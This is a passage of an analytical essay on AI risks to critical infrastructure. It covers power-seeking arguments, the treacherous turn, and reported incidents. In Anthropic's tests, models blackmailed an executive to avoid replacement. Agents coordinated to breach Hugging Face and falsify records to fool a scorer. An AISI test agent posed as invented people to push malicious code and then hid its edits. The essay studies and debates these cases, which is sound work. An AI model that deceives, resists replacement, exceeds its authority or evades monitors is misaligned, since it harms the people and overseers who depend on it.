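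A system can also earn a reward without doing the intended task, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a boat-racing program that circled the same targets for points and never finished the race. In a more recent case, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software obtained the original, submitted a copy and earned a high reward.

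A critic could reply that developers find and fix such mistakes, and that modern language models, unlike the coin program, understand what people mean. But understanding an instruction doesn't guarantee acting on it, just as an employee who knows the expenses policy can still pad a claim.

### Why almost any aim would favour resources

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the third premise in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that, without special precautions, even a robot that only plays chess would resist attempts to switch it off, copy itself onto other machines and gather resources, because this would help it play more and better chess. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless someone specifically counteracts them.

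Nick Bostrom generalised the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so a very capable system might have almost any final goal. Just as a pay rise helps someone saving for a house or a boat, a few intermediate goals will usually help the system whatever its final goal is: staying in existence, keeping its present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving its technology and acquiring resources.

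*Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), by Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, argues that intelligence does not bring with it an urge to survive or dominate. People got those urges from evolution, and AI has no such history. The computer scientist Stuart Russell answers that a machine doesn't need such urges to resist being switched off. A robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to stop anyone switching it off, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". LeCun replied in an online exchange that this reason disappears once the robot has delivered the coffee, and that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards.

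Providing the services people depend on most, such as electricity, is a job that never ends, unlike fetching coffee. A system that aims to keep the lights on therefore always has a reason to keep running. LeCun's safeguards could still restrain it if training produces them as developers intended, but the coin program shows that training may not do so.

A small calculation shows how much the third premise depends on having a choice. Suppose a system can either let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or keep running and choose among k others. If chance alone fixes how much it likes each outcome, the probability that its favourite is among the k is

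P = k / (k + 1)

If an AI system can choose among nine outcomes if it keeps running, it prefers to do so 90% of the time. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved a more general result of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. But if one of the nine outcomes follows at random, the system prefers to keep running only half the time, as long as its preferences are spread evenly around an average.

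The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow (2024) examines this more thoroughly in *Instrumental Divergence*. He imagines a superintelligent agent with randomly selected desires and asks which choices become more likely if it reasons well about means and ends. He finds a tendency to leave less to chance, to keep its current desires, and to choose options that offer more choices later. He finds no such tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concludes that the argument gives at best weak support for expecting a catastrophe.

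A defender can answer that shutdown closes off more choices than almost anything else, so the tendency to keep choices open may support much of Bostrom's argument. Developers also won't choose an AI's aims at random. They train systems to finish long, difficult jobs, and computing power and access help with such jobs more reliably than with a randomly chosen aim. However, developers also train systems to stay within their instructions, which choosing aims at random wouldn't do.

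Thorstad, who also doubts that AI will produce an intelligence explosion, thinks the argument fails to separate three claims: that power would help many agents reach their goals, that they are likely to seek it, and that they would seek enough of it to cause a catastrophe. In *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024), he argues that results like Turner's don't establish that AI is likely to disempower humanity. Most people would find an extra million pounds useful, for example, but very few rob banks. The usual reply is that people hold back partly out of conscience and partly for fear of the police, whereas a misaligned AI might lack a conscience and, if it were powerful enough, might have little reason to fear punishment.

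### When conflict pays

The fourth premise is a claim about costs and benefits. Suppose a system gets value C from carrying on with its work, V from a successful takeover and L from a failed one, after which people retrain it or shut it down. An attempt with probability p of success pays if

p × V + (1 − p) × L > C

If V is 100, C is 30 and L is 0, the system does better by turning against people only if its chance of winning is above 30%. A weak system's chance is far lower, so it does best to keep working.

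If people can't manage without the system, they may have to keep it running under tighter rules even after they catch it trying to turn against them. The system therefore loses less if an attempt fails. If L rises to 20, an attempt is worthwhile for the system whenever the chance of success is above 12.5%.

Dependence can also give an AI much of the power it would need to cause harm. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes two routes to catastrophe through critical systems. An AI could spread into them in pursuit of instrumental goals. Alternatively, people could install it in power grids, financial systems or nuclear command and later lose control of it, in which case it wouldn't have to break in.

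People could also make cooperation more attractive. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2024) proposes letting AI systems own property and make contracts, so that they have more to lose from a conflict. With C at 90 and L at 0, the system would need a better than 90% chance of winning for fighting to be the better choice. One drawback is that a system could also use its property to fight.

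These values are invented, and the formula describes a system that considers its whole future before it acts. The agents in the 2026 incidents were much less calculating.

### The treacherous turn

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued from the fourth premise that a system that will act against people once it is strong has good reason to cooperate while it is weak, and that a more intelligent system will see this more clearly. He called the later reversal a "treacherous turn". He imagined years in which each generation of AI is smarter than the last and causes fewer accidents, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. They then trust a system that is smart enough to cooperate only until it is strong enough to act against them.

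An AI can turn against people without having deceived them. In another of Bostrom's examples, an AI aims to make its sponsor happy, and at first the only way to do that is to work well. Later it becomes able to put electrodes in the sponsor's brain, which achieves the aim better. The aim never changed, so the AI had nothing to hide earlier.

A long record of useful service is less reassuring than it seems, as an example with invented numbers can show. Suppose a company thinks its AI is probably safe, but knows it might be careless or patient. A careless AI has a 1% chance of causing a visible incident each day, while a patient one behaves perfectly until it is strong. The table uses Bayes' rule to give the probability of each possibility after 300 days without an incident.

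| Kind of system | Probability at the start | After 300 days |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 80% | 88.4% |
| Careless | 10% | 0.5% |
| Patient | 10% | 11.1% |

The record almost rules out a careless system. It also makes a patient system slightly more likely than it was at the start, because a patient system would produce the same record as a safe one. Another 300 days would barely change these probabilities.

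The idea is hard to test because a system's good behaviour can never count as evidence against it. Other evidence can, such as the system's written reasoning, measurements of activity inside the model, or its behaviour when it believes nobody is watching. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has suggested an alternative, the "sordid stumble", in which a system with bad aims reveals them before it becomes good enough at hiding them.

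Some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, trained OpenAI's model o3 to follow rules against secretly breaking its instructions. Across 26 tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model also wrote more often that it was probably being tested, and further experiments suggested that this awareness explained part of the improvement.

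### Many systems failing in one crisis

Bostrom's scenario centres on one system that becomes strong enough to overcome any opposition. *What failure looks like* (2019), by Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, describes how many systems could fail together. His scenario is the closest to one in which society can't do without AI.

Christiano argues that when developers train AI by searching through a huge number of possible programs for ones that perform well, some of the programs they find may perform well as a way to gain influence. In his account, developers can't distinguish these programs from well-intentioned ones by testing their performance, so both kinds end up running companies and public services.

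Influence-seeking systems gain most by doing their jobs as long as institutions work normally. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack can change that. A few automated systems go wrong in the unfamiliar conditions, which makes the disturbance worse and puts more systems in situations that their training didn't cover. Eventually, the influence-seeking systems have little to gain from serving institutions that may not survive, so they stop cooperating. Christiano calls this a correlated automation failure. It resembles other cascades, except that some of the systems also have a reason to stop doing their jobs.

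In the formula above, the crisis lowers C for many systems at once. It may also raise p, because people are distracted and short of alternatives. The systems could therefore act at the same time without a secret agreement, just as depositors in a bank run do when they all react to the same news.

Operators would struggle to diagnose such a failure. If dispatch software gives strange orders during a storm, it could be misaligned, or it could be an ordinary program facing conditions it has never met. Barrett and colleagues make a related point, drawn from safety engineering, that an AI can operate exactly as trained and still contribute to a disaster. They also describe a distinction between passive loss of control, in which people stop supervising AI, and active loss of control, in which AI undermines their supervision. Christiano's scenario could begin as passive loss of control and end as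 active loss of control.

Christiano gives reasons to expect influence-seeking systems but doesn't measure how common they would be. Smaller crises would probably come first, giving people a chance to notice the danger. He expects people to understand the danger in general terms but to have trouble judging its size and to hesitate over costly precautions. The scenario also assumes that people can no longer take over from the machines. In 2015, Ukrainian electricity companies sent staff to work their substations by hand, so they could have survived a correlated automation failure, at least in their own service.

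### Blackmail at an invented company

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested whether AI models would harm a company that used them. In the best-known test, a model managed email at an invented firm, with instructions to promote American industrial competitiveness. It read emails showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it that afternoon with a system that had a different goal.

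The researchers tested 16 models from several developers. In the main comparison, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Nobody had told the models to use blackmail, and some wrote that it was unethical before doing it.

Some models used blackmail even when their replacement would have had the same goal, which looks like self-preservation. In a related test, some leaked secret documents because the company's goals conflicted with theirs, even without any threat of replacement. When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict, the models almost never misbehaved.

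Anthropic acknowledged that the tests were contrived, and said it knew of no such behaviour in real use. The model was given a threat, a secret and a deadline, and had few other ways to save its position. A model trained on many novels might simply continue the story. However, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, but only 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was in a test, which counts against this explanation. Even so, what a model writes about its beliefs may not be what drives its behaviour.

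In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) criticised research on scheming AI more broadly. They argued that, like earlier attempts to teach apes language, it relied on striking anecdotes, lacked proper comparisons, and described behaviour in words that assumed intent. Several of them worked at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models and that had an incident of its own a year later.

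Newer models misbehaved less. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported almost no behaviour of this kind, though the model often wrote that it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising tests, misbehaviour became somewhat more common.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone having scripted the attack. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which each agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve hidden data. Each agent was supposed to work alone.

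Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed. Agents that got stuck began leaving messages where other agents could find them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used this message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents divided up the work, and one handed out hundreds of assignments.

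On 11 July hundreds of the agents attacked Hugging Face, and about 700 took part in all. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model, and nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public.

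METR used AI to sort through the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the program that scored the test, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Exploration in case something useful turned up | 44 |
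| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to reset the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR didn't have time to check these classifications in detail. It concluded that the agents seemed to attack the scorer mainly to learn how it worked, and less to steal answers. The agents could already produce the flags by cheating, but they believed the scorer would check how they had got them. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the break-in didn't improve their scores.

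The incident supports the third premise's claim about resources. Two-thirds of these agents were interested in infrastructure or credentials they could share. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, told Dwarkesh Patel on his podcast that the agents did many things, such as working hard to get better internet access, for broad, opportunistic reasons.

The incident gives less support to the part of the argument about continued operation. Some agents volunteered for experiments that could end their own runs or make them fail, because the results would help the others. One coordinator told a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". Several volunteers had already decided that their own tasks were probably hopeless, so they had little reason to keep running, like LeCun's robot after it has delivered the coffee.

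The agents didn't wait until they were strong, either, and they planned in reasoning that OpenAI could read. At least 20% showed a clear interest in falsifying the records of their actions, but in the cases METR saw, they were trying to fool the automated scorer. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. This fits Goertzel's stumble much better than Bostrom's turn, although a system that was biding its time would have behaved well and so would not appear in this data.

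Many agents recognised that Hugging Face was out of bounds. A few refused to take part, and one avoided restarting or deleting the company's machines because of the ethical risk. According to OpenAI, another agent held off running unauthorised code until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it took as permission. A group of agents may therefore do things that some of its members would not do alone.

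On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last one. A reader suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and found communication and concealment useful. Both views can be true, because a system can develop instrumental goals just from having a task to complete.

Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the agents had a lasting aim to hurt Hugging Face or anyone else. They did keep a shared project going for days by passing on their work near the end of their runs. But they never controlled a service that the public depends on, and OpenAI says the events didn't affect its customers' data or how its products worked.

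The test also lacked the protections of a public product. When OpenAI later gave a model the usual ChatGPT instructions and software, its tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach.

The evidence about motives has limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read the transcripts. METR found no sign that the model had lied but couldn't rule it out. The investigation also didn't examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

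### Two tests by the UK AI Security Institute

Two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, agents in a British government test took unauthorised action against real people. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run, which leaves nine runs for Mythos 5, or about one in five of its 43. However, most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent.

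That agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code anyone may inspect and reuse. It researched the project's volunteers and posed as several invented people to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. Another agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used accounts and files it had left behind.

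The Hugging Face agents had rarely tried to deceive people, but this one did so at length without being told to. AISI had never before seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

However, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, and the agents had no specific instruction to leave outsiders alone. A mistake in the instructions made some runs look impossible to solve within the rules, though agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed. AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that its targets were real. If it thought they were part of the exercise, its lies are weaker evidence that it is willing to deceive people. AISI found no resulting harm, but in several cases the only safeguard was an alert person.

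In September AISI tested OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in a simulation and found that it carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks plant malicious code in software that other people install, so one successful attack can reach many services at once.

In OpenAI's own simulation, by contrast, Astra misbehaved less overall than Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 serious violations by Astra in 54,218 tasks, or about one in 1,600, compared with 73 by Sol. Some of Astra's violations were still worrying, such as using a credential it had found to read Slack messages. Astra also searched for credentials more often than Sol did.

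Both results could be right, because a model might break the rules less often than its predecessor across tens of thousands of tasks and still attempt one kind of attack more often in a different simulation. OpenAI also found that models of Astra's class could evade the monitors that read their reasoning, though so far mostly when researchers had told them to try. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in every setting. An electricity company that wanted to use Astra in its control room would still have to test it there.

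## How people could use a relied-on AI as a weapon

Suppose an electricity company tests Astra in its control room for a year and the model never breaks a rule. The company would still be vulnerable to anyone who can withdraw the model, change it or give it orders, and an obedient model would follow orders from an operator who wants to hurt someone.

The owner of an AI can do all of these things without breaking in. A government can do them if it can make the owner comply, by law or by threat. An intruder has to steal access and then stay undetected long enough to use it.

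### What an owner can threaten

An owner's simplest threat is to stop the service, and the strength of that threat depends largely on the customer's fallback. Suppose an owner cuts off a hospital for 20 days, or 480 hours, and the hospital loses £50,000 an hour with no service and £2,000 an hour once its fallback is running. The hospital would lose £24 million with no fallback, but £960,000 if the fallback ran from the start.

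| Situation | Hours until the fallback starts | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| No warning, slow fallback | 48 | £3.26 million |
| No warning, quick fallback | 4 | £1.15 million |
| Enough notice to prepare | 0 | £0.96 million |

If the hospital thinks there is a 50% chance that the owner will carry out the threat, it could reasonably pay up to half the loss to avoid it, or about £1.6 million in the first case and just under £0.5 million in the last.

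Cutting off a customer also harms the owner, which loses the fees, may have to pay damages, and gives its other customers a reason to look for another supplier. Its own staff may refuse to help or go to the newspapers. Customers depend on the owner most when it has no serious rival, and that is also when competition restrains it least.

An owner could also leave the service running and quietly change what it does. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. People noticed because the answers were bizarre, but a purchasing program that slightly favoured its owner's friends might go unnoticed for years.

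### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

In August 2026, OpenAI threatened to cut off Cursor, a large customer. SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, had just bought Cursor for $60 billion. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), published on 28 August, announced that OpenAI would end its contract to supply models to Cursor and proposed 12 November as the last day.

OpenAI wrote that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It said that after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company broke a contract with OpenAI, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI also felt a new responsibility for how customers would use Astra, and said it would not supply future models to Cursor.

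The decision also had a commercial side, because OpenAI sells a competing tool, Codex. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) described the withdrawal as turning access to models into a means of competing.

Cursor's users had other options. Shah and Kalia report in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* that, hours after the notice, Anthropic said it would add computing power for Claude in Cursor. Musk wrote that he "couldn't care less", while Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell said his company was talking to OpenAI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, adds that the existing models stayed available throughout, and that developers could have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly.

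The cut-off never happened. On 12 November OpenAI extended access without setting a new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the deal brings Astra to the tool, now renamed Grok Build, and strengthens the rules on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs. OpenAI hasn't explained why it changed its mind. Clubic repeats unconfirmed guesses from the news site TechCrunch, including that OpenAI wanted more revenue before selling shares to the public.

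Ending a contract under its terms is not an attack, whether for commercial or safety reasons. OpenAI gave nearly eleven weeks' notice, the longest the contract allowed, and in the hospital example that much notice would have prevented more than two-thirds of the loss. The same power would be a weapon if an owner used it without warning, against a customer with no alternative, to extract something the owner had no right to.

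### Governments that control a hub

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained how governments can exploit such power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Networks that carry money or information tend to grow around a few hubs, because new users want to join where most others already are. Companies build these hubs for efficiency, but a government with legal authority over one can use it against people far beyond its borders.

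Farrell and Newman describe two ways a state can use a hub as a weapon. In the "panopticon effect", named after a prison design in which one guard can watch every cell, the state watches others by monitoring the traffic that passes through the hub. In the "chokepoint effect", it cuts others off from the hub.

Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012, under American pressure, the European Union made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks, which then struggled to receive payment for the country's oil.

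To use a hub as a weapon, a state needs to have the hub at home and to have laws and agencies that let it give orders to whoever runs the hub. Farrell and Newman argue that the United States had the legal tools to watch foreigners' internet traffic but not to shut foreigners out of the internet.

AI has several possible chokepoints, and they work at very different speeds. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Restrictions on machines or chips take months or years to have their full effect, because a country can keep using the ones it already has. If a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can cut off access within hours. No government can recall copies of a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

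### The suspension of Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 the United States used this kind of power over a widely available AI model. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 three days earlier, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected security specialists. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government sent a letter ordering the company to suspend access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

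The government therefore made the decision, although Anthropic carried it out. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the decision to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around the model's safeguards and made it identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do the same. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent legal process for this.

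Fortune (2026) doubted the official reason for the order, suggesting that it may have had less to do with foreigners than with Anthropic, which President Trump had called an "out-of-control Radical Left AI company". The two sides had already clashed in February, when, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, Anthropic refused to supply a version of its model without the guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply-chain risk". But *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, so a grudge against Anthropic can't be the whole explanation.

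The government lifted the order on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it, and access returned the next day. Most customers lost little because Anthropic's other models kept working and, as Gartner (2026) pointed out, organisations had only had three days to start using Fable 5. Losing a model that had been running hospitals for three years would have done more harm.

The suspension caused alarm in Europe anyway. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, wrote that Washington had in effect used its "kill switch" for the first time. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called it a significant step towards making such cut-offs normal. But according to Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*, businesses resisted calls to buy from local suppliers, warning that isolation would make them less efficient.

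Farrell and Newman's argument only partly fits the case. A government did use its authority over one company to affect users around the world. But unlike the Western governments that made demands of Iran, it made no public demand of any foreign country, and it took the model away from Americans too. A safety order like this is not an attack, even if it is clumsy or unfair.

The pressure fell mainly on Anthropic. It trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses harmless requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about misuse, and a share of its computing power for testing and research. Any company might want to make such promises for security reasons, but they also show how much a government can obtain from an AI developer in less than three weeks.

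Some of the means for the panopticon effect also exist. Anthropic keeps customers' Fable data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. There is no sign that anyone has used this data for spying, but a state with the right legal powers could demand it, and it might contain a foreign company's plans or a ministry's draft policies.

An order as poorly targeted as the June one also hurts the government's own firms, which gives the government a reason to hold back. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to consider whether they need ways to check their users' nationality. That restraint may weaken if companies adopt such checks, because the next order could then spare Americans and cut off a single country.

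The loss of customers is a longer-term restraint on cut-offs. *Fable's Return and Fallout* argues that the suspension gives other countries a strong reason to develop their own models or find less restrictive partners. European firms' reluctance suggests that this will be slow, and until it happens, each further cut-off could still do damage.

### Seizing power with fewer helpers

A government could also turn AI on its own citizens, or a small group could use AI to take over the government, a danger that Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, such as soldiers, police officers and clerks. AI that can do their jobs would remove the need to persuade them.

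Civil servants can help defeat a coup by refusing to cooperate. In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp and a group of German officers took over Berlin, and the elected government fled. But civil servants would not carry out Kapp's orders, workers went on strike across the country, and he gave up after four days.

Suppose a plot needs 100 people to obey, and each has a 5% chance of refusing, independently of the others. If one refusal is enough to stop it, the chance of success is

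0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%

If AI replaces 90 of them, the chance rises to 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Real plotters can survive some refusals, and people copy one another, so these figures only illustrate why the number of people involved matters.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could help someone seize power. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI that obeys him personally instead of the law. Someone with access to an AI's training could give the AI a secret loyalty, and the army or the civil service could then install it without knowing. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, designing weapons or hacking. People inside an AI company are especially well placed to use the last two.

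Dependence on AI helps people who want to misuse it, because the AI is already in place. If the tax office couldn't work without AI, a president who wanted to misuse it there would not have to install it. Officials who might have refused to take part would have lost their jobs years earlier to ordinary budget cuts.

The most obvious objection is that until robots can do the physical work of soldiers and police, a coup still needs people with guns, and they can refuse. Davidson and colleagues are writing about systems more capable than today's, so the need for people delays the danger more than it removes it. How long depends on robots and military purchasing as well as on software.

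Another objection is that a plot's opponents will have AI too. Courts, opposition parties and rival companies could use it to uncover the plot, and a group with a lead of only a few months might not have time to exploit it. This objection is strong in a country where several developers have similar models, but weaker if one government department or laboratory keeps its best system to itself.

AI could also be harder to corrupt than people, because its developer can train it to refuse unlawful orders and it has no career to protect. But whoever controls the training can remove that refusal. In the February dispute, a private company acted as the check by declining to remove its guardrails, and the government could punish it for that. Davidson and colleagues therefore want rules against helping with coups, independent checks for hidden loyalties, and shared control of the most capable systems,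 so that no one person can direct them. Nobody has yet seized power this way, so the argument rests on past coups and forecasts of what AI will be able to do.

### Intruders who exploit trust in a supplier

An intruder lacks the owner's access but can sometimes get it by breaking into the supplier. In 2020 hackers did this to SolarWinds, an American company whose Orion software helps organisations manage their networks. They hid malicious code in Orion's updates, which customers' computers accepted as genuine because they carried SolarWinds' digital signature. The United States later attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

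SolarWinds estimated that up to 18,000 customers had installed a tainted update. In February 2021 the White House said the hackers went on to compromise nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, roughly one victim for every 165 exposed customers. SolarWinds later put the number hacked through its software below 100.

The attackers wanted secrets, so most of the customers were of little interest to them, and exploring a network takes skilled people a long time. Each additional victim also raised the chance of discovery. If each one has a 0.1% chance of exposing the operation, the chance of exposure is about 10% with 109 victims and almost 100% with 18,000. One victim, the security company FireEye, exposed the operation when it investigated a break-in on its own network and found the tainted update.

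Spies need to stay hidden, but an attacker who wanted to switch off as many systems as possible in one night would care much less about being discovered. For that kind of attack, the 18,000 would be a better guide to the danger than the 109.

An attack could spread through a compromised AI supplier in the same way. An intruder might alter the model or the instructions it receives, and every customer would go on trusting it. The tampering could also be harder to find than it was in Orion, where investigators could read the malicious code once they knew where to look. Nobody can read a change spread across a model's billions of weights as they would read code.

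An intruder would also face considerable difficulties. Leading AI developers guard their models closely, and routine tests might reveal a clumsy change. A saboteur would also gain little from an AI that can forecast demand but can't open a switch.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Attackers can also use AI to do their work for them. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic reported that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to try to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025. It said that a few of the attempts succeeded.

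According to Anthropic, AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. If those percentages measure labour, the same team could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. This would loosen one of the limits that protected most of SolarWinds' customers.

Security researchers doubted the claim. Anthropic published none of the technical traces that other defenders normally use to check one, and it had to correct an early statement that Claude made thousands of requests per second. China denied involvement. LeCun accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to frighten people into regulating its open-source competitors. Anthropic also reported that Claude had exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented login details, so the attackers had to spend time checking its claims.

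The doubts about what AI can do have weakened since the Hugging Face attack, which no person directed. The doubts about who ran the 2025 campaign and how much of it AI did are harder to settle without the missing evidence.

The campaign's victims did not rely on Claude, and the attackers used it as they might have used any hacking tool. The campaign is evidence that AI can save intruders work, but it provides little evidence about whether a system that a hospital depends on could become a weapon.

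### AI built to attack infrastructure

Armies might go further and build AI as a weapon. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, consider agents that plan and carry out whole cyber operations without human supervision. They think such agents could cause a catastrophe long before anyone builds a superintelligence. By "catastrophe" they mean losses at least roughly on the scale of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, not necessarily human extinction.

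They argue first that specialised AI tools can already handle nearly every stage of a cyberattack, so the main remaining problem is combining them into agents. They then argue that states would want to do this because threatening another country's electricity, fuel or water is a powerful means of coercion. A small state without nuclear weapons might also want a system that retaliates automatically if an enemy kills its leaders or cuts its communications. Fear of falling behind could push governments to deploy such agents before testing them properly.

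The last part of the argument is that if the army loses control, software may be harder to stop than a robot tank. A runaway tank soon needs fuel and ammunition, while software needs neither and can copy itself. Dubber and Lazar imagine an agent spread over computers in many countries that could keep running after defenders found and removed parts of it.

Dubber and Lazar acknowledge that they know of no public evidence that anyone has deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind. They call independent decision-making in messy, real networks the weakest link, because earlier successes came in orderly competitions. The Hugging Face attack makes that weakness look smaller than it did in 2025, but the agents in that attack ran on OpenAI's computers, where OpenAI could stop them. An agent spread across stolen machines would have to send large amounts of data between them over slow connections.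 Dubber and Lazar expect engineers to solve this problem within a few years, but they don't demonstrate a solution, and the catastrophe they describe depends on one.

The premise about governments is also open to doubt. Generals like weapons they can aim and recall, and an agent that spreads by itself might damage their own country. Dubber and Lazar acknowledge that nuclear-armed states have publicly favoured keeping AI out of launch decisions. They answer that cyberweapons are cheap and easy to deny, and that an agent could also escape during development.

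They answer the objection that such agents would be too fragile by arguing that computer networks are more orderly than battlefields. They point to WannaCry and NotPetya, two programs that spread around the world in 2017 and caused more than $14 billion of damage, although neither could adapt. Russian military hackers had aimed NotPetya at Ukraine, but it went far beyond that target. The attack also suggests a limit to such damage, since the shipping company Maersk lost most of its computers and rebuilt its network in about ten days.

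Such large programs could move around unnoticed in some places. Dubber and Lazar list several thefts in which hackers moved hundreds of gigabytes without timely detection. However, an agent spread across the world would have to escape notice in a great many places.

They doubt that a treaty would work, because showing cyberweapons to inspectors would make the weapons useless. They recommend keeping such agents away from proxy groups, developing better defences, dividing networks into separate parts, and preserving manual controls. Manual controls reduce the damage from any kind of attack, and they worked for the Ukrainian electricity companies in 2015.

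### An AI that wants weapons for itself

A general who gives an AI weapons intends to keep control of them, but Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger argue in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* (2018) that a self-improving AI would seek military power of its own accord.

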